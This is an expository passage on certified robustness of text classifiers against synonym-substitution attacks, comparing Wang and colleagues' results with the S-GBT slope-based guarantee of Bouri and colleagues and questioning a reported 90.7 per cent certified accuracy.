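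Wang and colleagues tested this training as a rival to their own method. On AG News, the convolutional classifier's clean accuracy fell from 92.3 to 89.4 per cent, and its accuracy under the genetic attack was 86.0 per cent. On Yahoo! Answers, its clean accuracy fell from 72.3 to 64.2 per cent. LSTMs hardly converged under this training, and their clean accuracy on Yahoo! Answers fell from 75.1 to 51.2 per cent. The method's own designers might have tuned it better. The share of texts that the method can prove safe may be lower than the accuracy under attack.

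Later methods try to reduce the slack or avoid it. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and derives a statistical guarantee from the votes. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, work with slopes. If Mⱼ is the steepest slope of a logit F with respect to input entry j, and Tⱼₖ limits how fast that slope changes as entry k moves, their guarantee is

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

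Training penalises large values of M and T. Because M limits the slope everywhere, the first sum is a valid guarantee by itself, and adding the second can only loosen that guarantee. Any improvement from T must therefore come from its effect on training, which favours smoother models.

Bouri and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 90.7 per cent on Yahoo data, about 23 points above a method that uses M alone. Certified accuracy over all texts cannot exceed clean accuracy, and Wang and colleagues' ordinary classifiers reached only 72 to 75 per cent on Yahoo! Answers. The 90.7 per cent may therefore cover only texts that the model first labelled correctly, or a different version of the task. Bouri and colleagues' method applies only to LSTMs and convolutional networks, not to BERT.

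Every certificate depends on its list of substitutions. Bouri and colleagues acknowledge that many methods assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use, which is often unrealistic. A longer list covers more attacks but makes the boxes larger and the guarantee harder to obtain. It may also include words that should change the label. If "passable" were on the list for "good", the film classifier could be certified on "good film" only if it also labelled "passable film" positive.
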